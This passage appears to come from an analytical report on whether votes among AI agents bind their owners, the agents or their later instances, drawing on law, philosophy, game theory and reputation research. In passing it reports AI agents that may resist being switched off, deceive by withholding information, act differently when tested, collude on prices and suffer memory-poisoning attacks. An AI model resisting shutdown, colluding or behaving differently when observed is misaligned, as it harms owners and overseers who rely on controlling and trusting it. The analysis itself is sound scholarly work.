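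A better reply comes from Hart's own account of law. He thought that only the officials of a legal system need to accept its basic rules as standards, while ordinary citizens can obey for any reason, including fear. If that is right, the cap can be a genuine rule that covers the agents even if they don't accept it. The people who run the computing service could act as the officials, and the agents would be like citizens who obey only to avoid a penalty.

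Software also makes enforcement less dependent on acceptance. David Hume observed that even a tyrant has to lead his guards by their opinions, since he can't force them all himself. A government that uses people to enforce its rules therefore needs some of them to accept its authority. A program runs whether or not anyone accepts its rules, so it can keep enforcing a limit that nobody agrees with or remembers choosing.

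Whose decision such a limit enforces depends on what would happen if the group decided differently. If a vote to repeal the cap would make the program lift it, the program is enforcing the agents' decision. If only the administrator can lift the cap, the administrator's decision binds the five agents, however they voted.

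## The view that only the people behind the agents are bound

Some people think of AI agents, however capable they become, as being like a ticket machine in a car park. When a driver puts in money and gets a ticket, the contract binds the driver and the company that runs the car park, but not the machine, even if nobody is watching it. On this view, five agents that vote for a 20-unit cap have decided nothing in their own right. The cap binds their principals if the principals agreed to honour the result, and otherwise it binds nobody.

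An older argument for this view was that programs do only what somebody programmed them to do, so their decisions are really the programmer's. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites legal scholars who made it in the 2000s and replies that it is no longer accurate, because AI agents can deceive people, for instance by strategically withholding information.

A better argument is that a binding decision needs someone who can answer for it. An AI agent has no money of its own to pay compensation, and nobody can sue it. A legislature could change that, but companies that build or use AI agents may still point to the agents' autonomy to escape blame, which Kolt calls the "computer as scapegoat" problem. That excuse becomes easier to make if the law treats the agents' decisions as the agents' own.

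### How the law treats agreements between programs

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the key provision, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The contract is between the parties, not the programs. The drafters called an electronic agent a tool with no will of its own, and said the intention to make a contract comes from the people who program and use it. They also foresaw programs that could learn and write their own instructions, and expected that courts might then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" differently.

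The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is normally a person or organisation that agrees to act for somebody else. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, says that a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal. It describes programs as "at present" being "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for change and that the Restatement cites only one article in support. Scholars disagree about whether the Restatement's position is right. One compromise would apply more of agency law to programs as they become more autonomous. But Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks this would fail where people need it most, because principals are not liable for what agents do outside their authority.

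*Quoine v B2C2* is the leading case on bad deals made by programs. In 2017, trading programs on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine exchanged ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the firm that had profited, sued. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that the programs had formed contracts, although the traders didn't know beforehand whether there would be any contracts or on what terms. The traders had chosen to trade this way and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

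Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 had no right to exploit. To determine what B2C2 knew, the court looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer from the writing of the program until the trades. It asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether the program was meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The court found that the program was not meant to do so.

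This reasoning fits AI agents only partly. The court was discussing programs that always give the same output for the same input, whereas an agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same request. It is also unclear who counts as the agent's programmer, since it could be the model's developer, the company that wrote the instructions or the user who assigned the job. But the court's point about consent doesn't seem to require predictable programs, because people can also agree to accept the result of a coin toss.

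In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Air Canada then refused the application because its policy excluded trips already taken. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and awarded $650.88 in damages. The award was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, so the case supports holding companies responsible for what their AI systems tell people but is weaker evidence that an AI system can commit a company to a deal.

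A 2026 ruling takes the same approach to much more capable software. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's website for users, under a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. A judge sided with Amazon in March, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the question on appeal as one no court had settled before. The appeals court held that the user, not the assistant or Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person", in a passage that the law firm ZwillGen quotes. The court left the ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

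The ruling is about computer access and does not directly cover contracts. It also depended partly on how Perplexity built the assistant, which, according to Ballard Spahr (2026), sent screen information through the user's own device. With a different design, a court might decide that Perplexity itself was accessing Amazon. Even then, the company would be responsible, not its software. The same is true of *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software for screening job applicants. As Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains, the court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, the company selling the software, was an agent of the employers who used it.

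None of these cases involved a vote among AI agents, so one can only infer what they mean for the cap.

### If all five agents have one owner

If one company owns all five computing agents, their vote can't create a contract, because a contract needs at least two parties. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act likewise requires a transaction to involve two or more persons. Legally, the cap is more like a budget that the company has set for itself using software. The company can follow the vote, ignore it or raise the cap to 35 units at any time. Nobody inside the arrangement has a legal complaint if it does, because the company is the only party.

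Outsiders might have a claim against the company. If the company promised a customer that a job would get at least 20 units a day, the customer can hold the company to that promise, whether or not the agents voted.

On this view, the company is therefore bound only by what it has promised other people. The agents cannot restrain their owner, even if the owner set up the vote for that purpose.

### If the agents have five owners

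With five owners there can be a contract, and what it requires depends on who authorised the voting rule.

| Where the voting rule came from | Whom the cap binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The owners agreed to accept majority votes | All five owners, including the two whose agents voted against it | The owners, or the agents if the agreement lets them repeal it |
| The operator of the computing service put the rule in its terms, which every owner accepted | All five owners, at least towards the operator | The operator, if its terms allow this |
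| The owners told their agents to obtain computing time, and the agents came up with the vote | The owners whose instructions covered accepting a majority vote | The owners who are bound, by agreement |
| Nobody adopted a rule, but the agents fell into the habit of using 20 units | Nobody | Nobody in particular |

The view in the first row resolves the problem of the 35-unit job much as a contract between A-corps would. If that job's owner agreed to majority voting, the owner is bound regardless of what the day-two instance remembers. By using 35 units, the instance leaves each of the other four agents 3.75 units short, and their owners could together claim the cost of buying the missing 15 units elsewhere.

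The third row is harder. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* suggests asking whether an agent stayed within the "decision envelope" that its principal delegated. An instruction to get computing time at a good price probably covers buying 20 units, but whether it covers letting four competitors' agents decide how much the owner may use is less clear. If the two outvoted owners never gave that permission, the cap may not bind them. It may not bind the other three either, since their agents presumably accepted it on the understanding that everyone would.

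Two doctrines could still bind an owner who gave no permission. Under apparent authority, an owner is bound if the owner's own words or conduct gave others good reason to think the agent had permission. Under ratification, someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal may be treated as having authorised it. So an owner who knew about the cap and accepted the benefit of the 20 units it protected on day one might be unable to reject the cap on day two. Both doctrines are about agents in the legal sense, and the Restatement says programs are not agents in that sense. A court would have to extend the doctrines to programs or reach the same result through ordinary contract law.

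Delegation complicates this. Suppose the five agents create a sixth to share out the computing time, and it gives one job too much. Kolt notes that human agents can usually appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe their principal consents, or in an emergency. The sixth agent might be working for one owner, all five or none of them.

### Whether binding the owner controls the agent

If the owner of the 35-unit job is bound, the owner has to get the agent to stop at 20. Employers influence their staff through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt, who draws on agency law without claiming that it applies directly to AI agents, argues that all three methods work badly on them. Pay and fines work only on an agent that cares about money, and making an AI agent care about money could create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Supervision is difficult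 when agents act faster than people can follow, and AI agents that monitor other AI agents may fail in the same ways. Switching an agent off may be expensive if a business relies on it, and difficult if the agent resists.

These problems don't release the owner. A restaurant is liable for poisoning its customers even if its kitchen is hard to supervise. Owners also have means of control that employers lack, such as a permission setting that blocks the 21st unit. But Kolt's argument weakens one reason for binding owners, that liable owners will control their agents.

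In ordinary agency law, someone who has less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for harm the agent does. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that applying this rule to AI would let operators avoid liability by not controlling their programs.

### Rules that nobody authorised

The last row of the table, where the agents merely fall into a habit, may turn out to be the most common case. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) starts from Hobbes's idea that an actor who makes an agreement with authority binds the person who gave that authority. That works well for a single deal between two AI agents. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they settle on going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised, even though somebody authorised each deal.

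Baronchelli's first examples are about prices. In a simulated market, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose. Firms that use such agents can get some of the benefits of fixing prices without agreeing to anything.

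Something similar could happen if agents with different owners traded computing time in pairs. Suppose that after a month, none of them will deal with an agent that uses more than 20 units a day. An owner who uses 35 units breaks no contract, so defenders of the view would say that this rule binds nobody. Yet the other agents may all refuse to sell to that owner's agent, and the owner would have nobody to sue or ask for an exception.

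An owner might not notice that a weaker agent got them a worse deal. Baronchelli describes an experiment at Anthropic in December 2025, in which Claude models bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the participant and for $65 when a stronger one did. People with the weaker model did worse overall, but they rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did. This is a difficulty for a view that relies on the principals' consent, because they consented to the deals without being able to see what a better agent would have got them.

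Hobbes would have put one sovereign in charge. Baronchelli thinks we are more likely to get a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, and would prefer to divide the powers among different institutions, as markets do. Baronchelli's test is whether someone harmed by such a rule can reach a person with the authority to put it right. This seems a better question than who wrote the rule, because it can be answered even when nobody wrote it.

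### Harms that no one can fairly answer for

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety standards were very poor, but no individual was legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) uses the case to illustrate a "responsibility gap", a serious harm for which individuals' combined responsibility is too small.

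Groups of AI agents could also produce such gaps. Suppose one of the five computing agents works for a hospital, and the cap delays its overnight check of test results, which harms a patient. Each owner may have had good reason to accept majority voting, each agent may have voted sensibly given the information it had, and the operator may have run the system as promised.

A defender of the view can accept that nobody is to blame. List concedes that responsibility gaps being unpleasant doesn't prove that a group must be responsible. If an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians causes a stampede, people may get hurt even though nobody did anything wrong. The hospital case is different because people who let software ration computing time can foresee that some urgent job will run late.

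List thinks that an organised group can itself be responsible if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has the information it needs and controls its choices. He sees no conceptual reason why future robots could not meet the same conditions. Holding such robots responsible would fill the gap, but it would mean giving up the view that only people and their organisations are bound, so defenders of that view need another way to fill it.

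The people behind the agents could settle in advance who will pay. Da Silva quotes List's 2021 proposal that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it functions as a moral agent "and/or there is some liability-transfer agreement in place". Such an agreement keeps liability with people. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the hospital case, the operator might therefore be liable, because it could have reserved some computing time for emergencies.

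Da Silva objects to both of List's options. Requiring moral AI could keep useful medical systems off the market, although regulators can already check how well such systems perform and withdraw the dangerous ones. Da Silva also wrote that AI able to reason at all was still largely conceptual. That claim is out of date, but a system can reason well and still be unfit to bear responsibility, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

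Da Silva objects that transferring liability is unfair, because the law shouldn't treat someone as fully responsible for a harm when nobody is. A company's directors at least agreed to a role that carries liability, but nobody has agreed to such a role for an AI system. This objection seems too strong for the computing case, since the owners and the operator chose to use the agents and profit from them, and they can be made to pay for the damage without being blamed for it. Da Silva instead proposes no-fault insurance, which would compensate the patient without finding anyone at fault. It might also give the operator less reason to reserve time for emergencies, unless the premiums depended on such precautions.

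The other reply is to hold the organisation that deployed the AI responsible, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. Da Silva thinks this is the most plausible form of strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and that it needs no special rules for AI. It works well when one company owns all five agents. When five companies own one agent each, none of them deployed the group, so they should agree on how to share the cost of any harm in the same contract that sets up the vote. If the 20-unit rule emerged from thousands of separate deals, there is no such contract. Insurance might compensate an owner whom the rule shuts out, but the other agents would still refuse to trade with that owner's agent.

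## Whether the members must last

If a decision binds only the agents' owners, it hardly matters that the agents restart every night. But anyone who thinks that the agents themselves, or their group, can make binding decisions has to explain how a decision can outlast all the members who made it, as the decisions of human institutions routinely do.

### Juries, companies and parliaments

A jury exists to make one decision, and the judge discharges the jurors once they have delivered their verdict. They may later forget the evidence or come to think they were wrong, but this usually doesn't affect the outcome. The court has recorded the verdict and entered a judgment, and other officials collect the damages or run the prison.

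A company outlives its founders because the law treats it as the same legal person whoever owns or runs it. It makes contracts in its own name, and its current directors must see that it performs them. If a new board refuses, the other party can sue.

When the British Parliament dissolves before an election, every seat in the House of Commons falls vacant at once, much like an overnight restart. Bills that have not passed lapse, but acts that have passed remain law, even if none of the people who voted for them return. Under the traditional doctrine, a parliament cannot bind its successors, so the new one can repeal any of these acts. An old act therefore fully binds citizens and courts, but it binds the new parliament only in the weak sense that it must follow a procedure to change the act.

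| Body | What ends | What remains | How the decision can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | The whole body | The court's record, its judgment and the officials who enforce it | A court sets the verdict aside |
| Company | The founders' lives and the directors' terms | The legal person, its offices, property and records, and outside courts | The company performs the contract or the other party releases it |
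| Parliament | The members' seats | The statute book, the courts, the civil service and the rules for passing and repealing laws | A later parliament repeals the law |

In all of these cases, the decision depends on clerks, judges and civil servants, who don't all leave at once, rather than on what the members remember. So the members need not last, provided that the people or systems that carry out their decisions do. If the operator of the computing service keeps a record of the vote and acts on it, the 20-unit cap could remain in force after the restart, much as a verdict stands after the jury disbands.

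However, a verdict binds the parties to the case, not the jurors. The five agents wanted to bind themselves and whoever took their places, which makes them more like a parliament. If the day-two instances inherit the cap the way a new parliament inherits old laws, the instance with the 35-unit job has to stop at 20 units until a majority votes to repeal the cap.

### Binding the next generation

Thomas Jefferson denied that the dead could bind the living. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, he argued from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and take what it produces without owning it.

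Thomas Jefferson imagined a generation whose members are born on the same day, come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they can take on debts for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one. If they could borrow for longer, he argued, they could use up the produce of the land for generations to come, and the earth would belong to the dead.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson worked out how long it takes for half the adults alive at any moment to die. Using mortality tables by the French naturalist Buffon, he got 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He concluded that every public debt, law and constitution expires after that time, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

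Like Jefferson's imaginary generation, the computing agents all start together in the morning and all end together at night. On his principle, they could bind themselves only until the restart. If a different one of the five restarted each night instead, the cap would last until the third night, when most of the original voters would be gone.

But Jefferson treated a single death differently. Heirs often have to pay a dead person's debts, and he thought this was because the surviving society had made a law attaching the debts to the land. When a whole generation dies at once, no society survives to make such a law. The operator, however, outlasts the five agents, and could rule that whoever takes over an agent's share of computing time also takes over its obligations. Jefferson's argument therefore counts against the idea that a vote alone binds the next day's instances, but not against the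 idea that a vote and a continuing rule together bind them.

Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is no substitute for letting it lapse, because factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal harder. Five agents that can vote in seconds face fewer of these obstacles, but they may not know that there is anything to repeal.

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison pointed out that some debts pay for things that benefit later people, such as the defeat of an invader. He thought those who benefit should bear the cost. Suppose the day-one agents borrowed 50 units from another group to build a search index, and the day-two instances use it. It seems fair for the day-two instances to repay the 50 units, whoever borrowed them. The cap is less clear, because the day-two instances could get the same benefit by holding a new vote.

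Madison also worried that if laws needed fresh consent whenever new members joined a society, either everyone would have to pass every law again or the newcomers would have to expressly accept majority rule. To avoid this, he relied on tacit assent, which he thought one could infer when nobody openly objects.

Silence is evidence of tacit assent only from someone who knows about the decision and could have objected. In a group that replaces all its members every night, a new instance might meet this condition if it has read the record of the vote, has a way to object and goes on using the shared computing time.

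### Later selves

Jefferson and Madison took for granted that each person stays the same person until death. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that even this is a matter of degree. His *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) contrasts two views of personal identity. On the Simple View, whether some future person will be me is a deep fact that holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, identity consists in links of body and mind, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a trait of character. Two parts of a life can share many such links or very few. Where there are few, Parfit suggests that we might speak of an earlier and a later self.

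In his example, a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. His ideals do fade, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

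We usually think that people of sound mind can release others from promises made to them. Parfit thinks the wife might regard herself as bound even if her cynical, middle-aged husband releases her, because she made her promise to the young man she married. On this view, the husband is only that man's later self, and the person who could release her no longer exists.

Parfit also asks whether people who *make* promises are no longer bound by them once they have changed enough, and he thinks the Complex View supports the answer "yes". I can promise to help you and all your later selves, since I can promise to help anyone. But if I promise that I and all my later selves will help you, someone can plausibly reply that I can bind only my present self.

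If the day-two instances are later selves of the day-one voters, this means the vote could not oblige them to keep to the cap. The voters could owe it to all five of those instances that nobody exceeds 20 units, but they could not make any of the five owe anything.

Parfit stresses that the Complex View makes such claims more plausible without proving them. Later selves might also inherit commitments, as some people think children inherit their parents'. And an overnight restart may not create a new self in Parfit's sense. He suggests that a change of character matters more than a loss of memory when judging whether people still deserve punishment for old crimes. Restarting an agent with the same weights and instructions wipes its memory but leaves its character much as it was, while replacing the model and keeping its notes preserves the memory but changes the character. If Parfit's suggestion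 also applies to promises, replacing the model could do more than an ordinary restart to free an agent from its agreements.

### Having one life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard replies that we have practical reasons to regard ourselves as one agent over time, even if Parfit is right that no deep fact makes us so. She begins with why we regard ourselves as one agent at a single moment. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, neither would achieve anything. You have only one body, so you have to settle the conflict somehow. When you deliberate, you also think of yourself as choosing between your desires rather than waiting to see which one wins.

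Most of what people care about, such as careers and friendships, takes time, and even a trivial action extends some way into the future. To choose such things, you have to identify with the person who will carry them on. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," and she thinks people usually get this order of explanation backwards. She therefore sees no clear sense in the idea of a self that exists only in the present and might ask why it should cooperate with later selves.

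Parfit compares a person to a nation. After the Norman Conquest, it may be unclear whether the same nation survived, but once we know what changed, there is nothing more to learn. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which exists because people have adopted a way of settling conflicts, making decisions and planning together. A state has to treat itself as continuing to exist if it is to do any of these things.

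Korsgaard also discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's imaginary society, which gives everyone over thirty a new body once a year by replicating them in new matter. She would count each series of replicas as one person, since it could carry out plans and keep up relationships. An AI agent that works on one project for a month and restarts every night looks rather similar.

By inference from Korsgaard's argument, whether the day-two instance is the agent that voted depends partly on what it is doing. If it is halfway through a month-long project, it has to treat the earlier instance's decisions about the project as its own, and it would be odd to keep the earlier instance's half-finished code but disown its vote. If the 35-unit job arrived this morning and will be finished tonight, the argument gives the instance much less reason to see itself as the voter.

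It would also matter who made the changes between one day and the next. Korsgaard thinks that people can drastically change their own character and remain the same person, but that a surgeon who alters it for them may break the continuity. On her view, notes that an agent writes for its successor would preserve more continuity than the same notes written by an operator.

### Whether five copies are five members

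Even if all five computing agents run on the same weights, Korsgaard would probably not count them as a single agent, at least by default. In a footnote, she denies that copies existing at the same time make up one person, because they would not necessarily lead a common life.

In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* (2017), the philosopher Carol Rovane offers a more general way to count agents. She argues that any agent, not just a group, depends on the kind of commitment to rational unity that Collins described. Keeping to that commitment takes effort, which people make for the sake of some project. The project sets the agent's boundaries, which may include a whole human life, part of one, or parts of several lives at once.

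Rovane disagrees here with Korsgaard, who thinks that having one body puts overwhelming pressure on a human being to be one agent. Rovane accepts that a body needs coordinated movement, but many animals have that without being rational agents. The case of AI agents lends her view some support, because it is hard to say what an AI agent's one body would be. An account or a set of tools might count as one, but several agents can share an account, and one agent can use many.

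Her main example is a philosophy department designing a doctoral programme. If the members simply vote, the only answer they can give a student who questions a requirement is that the vote went that way. If they instead pool every consideration that any of them thinks relevant and work out what these support together, the department has a point of view of its own. The thoughts its members contribute belong to that point of view, and each member has a slightly smaller point of view left for everything else.

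Rovane wrote about human beings, but her account suggests that identical weights don't determine how many agents there are. If each copy considers only its own job and bargains for computing time, there are five agents. If the copies pool everything they know about all five jobs and work out how best to divide the time, there may be one agent thinking in five places. Their 3–2 vote points to five agents, particularly if each copy voted to protect its own job.

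Whether the copies are one agent or five matters because a single agent has little use for a binding vote. When a person weighs three considerations against two, nobody is outvoted, and nobody else can hold the person to that conclusion the next day unless the person promised something. So if the copies form one agent, the problem of dissenting members goes away because there are no members to bind. If they are five agents, they may be able to bind one another, but we still have to explain what their votes mean for the next day's instances.

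### Caring about tomorrow

Even if the day-two instance is a new agent, it might keep the agreement out of concern for the future. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents face the same choice every day, with the payoffs used earlier for penalties. Each gets 3 if both keep an agreement and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. No court or program enforces the agreement. Each agent keeps it until the other breaks it, and from then on breaks it every day.

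Let *β* be the weight that an agent gives to tomorrow's payoff compared with today's, where 0 means that tomorrow doesn't matter and 1 means that it matters just as much. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth

3 + 3*β* + 3*β*² + … = 3/(1 − *β*)

Breaking it today brings 5 now and 1 on every later day, which is worth

5 + *β* + *β*² + … = 5 + *β*/(1 − *β*)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *β*) + *β*, which simplifies to *β* ≥ 1/2. For example, when *β* is 0.8, keeping it is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 9. When *β* is 0.2, keeping it is worth 3.75 and breaking it is worth 5.25.

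Like delayed penalties, retaliation can't deter an instance that cares only about its own run, because such an instance gives tomorrow a weight of zero. But retaliation can deter an instance whose goal extends beyond its run. If the goal is to keep a hospital's records available all month, tomorrow's computing time matters to the instance even though another instance will use it. Such an instance could give tomorrow a weight of 0.8 and still be gone by midnight. Conversely, an agent with a perfect memory could give tomorrow a weight of zero if its only job ends today.

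The one-week limit on the cap causes a separate problem. Neither agent can retaliate after day seven, so both break the agreement that day. They can foresee this on day six, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter them then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The agreement can hold only if the agents expect to go on sharing computing time afterwards or don't know when their dealings will end.

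Retaliation also has to reach the agent that broke the agreement. Suppose that this agent has a chance *q* of coming back under a new name and getting the trust that a stranger would get. Breaking the agreement once is then worth

5 + *β*[3*q* + (1 − *q*)]/(1 − *β*)

and keeping it is at least as good only if *β* ≥ 1/(2 − *q*). With no chance of escape, this gives one half, as before. If an agent escapes half the time, tomorrow needs a weight of at least two thirds. If it always escapes, no weight below one is enough.

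### Eight conditions for reputation

AI agents can easily change names on the open internet. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation therefore can't make the agents trustworthy. They describe reputation as a loop in which others observe and rate what someone does, the rating affects who will deal with that person, and the resulting gain or loss affects what the person does next. They list eight conditions that this loop needs and argue that AI agents undermine all of them.

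| Condition | What it requires | The problem with AI agents, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The agent that earned a rating is the one that carries it | An operator can replace the model, instructions or tools behind a name |
| Continuous behaviour | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Behaviour changes with instructions, long conversations and model updates |
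| Repeated dealings | The same parties meet again | A different agent may turn up under the same name |
| Memory | The agent and the community both keep records | Contexts reset, and others can delete or falsify stored memory |
| Observability | Others can see or reliably learn what the agent did | An agent may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts the agent | Punishment leaves the weights unchanged, and the agent may not experience it as a loss |
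| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | A fresh instance takes seconds to start |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and behave better | Instances work in separate contexts and don't learn from one another's punishment |

Hu and colleagues trace these problems to four features of AI agents:

- **Replaceable parts.** An agent has no fixed boundary, since others can change its parts one at a time.
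- **A changeable persona.** In one experiment they cite, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster.
- **Detachable memory.** In another, attackers planted false memories in agents 98.2% of the time just by sending them queries.
- **Easy copying.** Anyone who clones a trusted agent gets its abilities without its history.

Hu and colleagues call such agents "dissociative", by analogy with dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Courts have long struggled to decide whether one personality should answer for another's crime, and whether one can bind the others by contract. They think AI agents are a harder case because, unlike a person's different personalities, the agents don't share a body.

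Hu and colleagues expect four things to go wrong as a result. People can't tell which agent they are dealing with, and an agent's record doesn't predict what it will do. Ratings become misleading, because a dishonest agent could make thousands of small, honest deals in a few hours and use the resulting score to cheat in one large deal. Finally, punishment doesn't reform agents, because an agent with fixed weights doesn't change through experience. Hu and colleagues also reject the other purposes of punishment that H. L. A. Hart discussed for AI agents. A threat doesn't deter an agent that carries no expectations from one session to the next, retribution makes no sense if the agent can't suffer, and locking up one instance is pointless when an identical one can replace it.

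### Objections to the reputation argument

Hu and colleagues discuss the objection that companies have no bodies and still have reputations. They reply that a company's reputation works through people, who can lose their money, jobs or freedom. This is reasonable, but an AI agent's reputation could work through its owner in the same way. They think this works today, when most agents have an identifiable operator, but less well in long chains of delegation, where somebody may take the blame for things they could not control, and not at all for agents that nobody owns. They cite blockchain agents that already control their own wallets.

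They also consider whether better technology could help. More stable models would reduce the problem of changing personas, but an operator could still swap one model for another. Models that kept learning after release could learn from punishment, but their behaviour would also keep changing, so their records would be a worse guide. They respond to the objection that online marketplaces already rely on ratings by arguing that products don't silently change and that manufacturers are liable for defects.

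Another objection is that human identity is fluid too, as Parfit argued. Hu and colleagues answer that nobody can copy a human being, run the copies in parallel or reset a person to last week. They also reject the charge that their analogy trivialises a serious disorder, saying that they are comparing governance problems, not people's experiences.

The argument from copying and replaceable parts seems strong, but the argument from suffering seems weaker. In the repeated game, an agent keeps the agreement if its choices respond to what will happen in later rounds, whether or not it would feel a loss. A goal in its instructions might be enough to make its choices respond in this way.

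Hu and colleagues also concede that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated groups of AI agents, has worked. They note that its agents had persistent identities and stable configurations, and that nobody was attacking the system. They take this to confirm that reputation works under such conditions, which the open internet does not provide. But a private service with five registered computing agents probably could. So the paper makes a good case against trusting the ratings of unfamiliar agents, but a weaker one against relying on reputation within a closed group.

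Not every binding decision depends on the group's reputation. Reputation matters a good deal for Pettit's idea of a group that stakes its future credibility on a pledge, but a jury's verdict holds even though the jury disbands after delivering it.

### Rules built in beforehand

Hu and colleagues want to replace rating and punishment with controls that work before or during an agent's actions. They propose three:

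- **Tying the name to the configuration.** A cryptographic proof would link an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation.
- **Monitoring.** Software would continuously compare what the agent does with what its operator declared it would do.
- **Automatic intervention.** If the agent departed from the declared behaviour, the system would restrict it, isolate it or shut it down.

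Tying names to configurations still leaves room for reputation, since an agent that stayed the same could build one up. Hu and colleagues leave open how large a change has to be to count as a new configuration. If every new line in a memory file counts, no agent will keep a reputation for a whole day, while an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions without anyone noticing if only a new model counts.

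Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), drawing on a workshop they held in August, propose giving AI agents a lasting identity through an outside registry. The registry would know which person or company is responsible for each agent. Others would see only a pseudonymous number, like a licence plate, and could ask the registry to trace it if something went wrong. The system would have to work for agents that exist "for 20 milliseconds or 20 years" and record how agents descend from one another when someone forks, clones or merges them.

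A registry also partly answers the argument about easily created names. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that fake identities can defeat any useful reputation score that treats all participants alike, and a finding that such attacks are always possible without a central authority. A registry that limits how many identities each owner can have is such an authority. Hu and colleagues would still object that a registration number identifies the container, not what is inside. Hadfield and colleagues partly address this with a profile that lists the agent's model, principal and permissions, but the profile would help only if somebody kept it up to date and checked it.

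For the computing agents, a registry could link a day-two instance to the day-one voter it descends from. That would be enough to send a penalty to the right owner, but not to achieve what Arbel and colleagues call thick identity. The group would also need a rule for what descendants inherit. If an operator forks one of the dissenting agents overnight, the registry can link both new instances to the same voter, but the group must still decide whether they have one vote or two, and whether they share 20 units or get 20 each.

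### What memory changes in practice

A written record is the obvious way to help new instances keep old decisions. The AI Village, a long-running project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives some idea of how well this works. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, is an outside observer's account of the project. The Village has 27 agents, based on models from various companies, which work eight hours a day on goals such as reducing global poverty. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent condenses it and starts the next session with the condensed version.

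These files preserve conclusions but tend to lose the reasons and doubts behind them. For example, an agent may read that it checked a document thoroughly when the check was incomplete. The agents also write handoff notes, guides for newcomers and lists of lessons learned, but rarely go back to them. They can now search the Village's history, but Kozobarich reports that this has not led them to use it.

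The TerraLingua study, which Kozobarich also describes, had a similar result. Researchers put agents in a simulated world where the agents could leave written artifacts for others. Information became more stable across agents and over time when later agents read, changed and combined the artifacts. Artifacts that nobody reused did little for collective memory. When the researchers encouraged more creativity, the agents produced more artifacts in the short term, but their society became less stable because they spent less effort on basic tasks such as gathering resources.

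A record can also preserve a decision after the reason for it has proved false. In one Village game, some agents were secretly saboteurs, and the group voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day an administrator explained that the failure had been genuine. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them noted in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any later instance that relies on this note will inherit both the decision and the false reason.

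As with Bratman's institutions, an instance that doesn't know why the group adopted the cap will struggle to tell when to reconsider it. A note that reads "maximum 20 units" would be more useful if it also included the reason, the voting rule, the end date and how to propose a repeal. It would also help if software loaded the note into every new context instead of leaving agents to find it.

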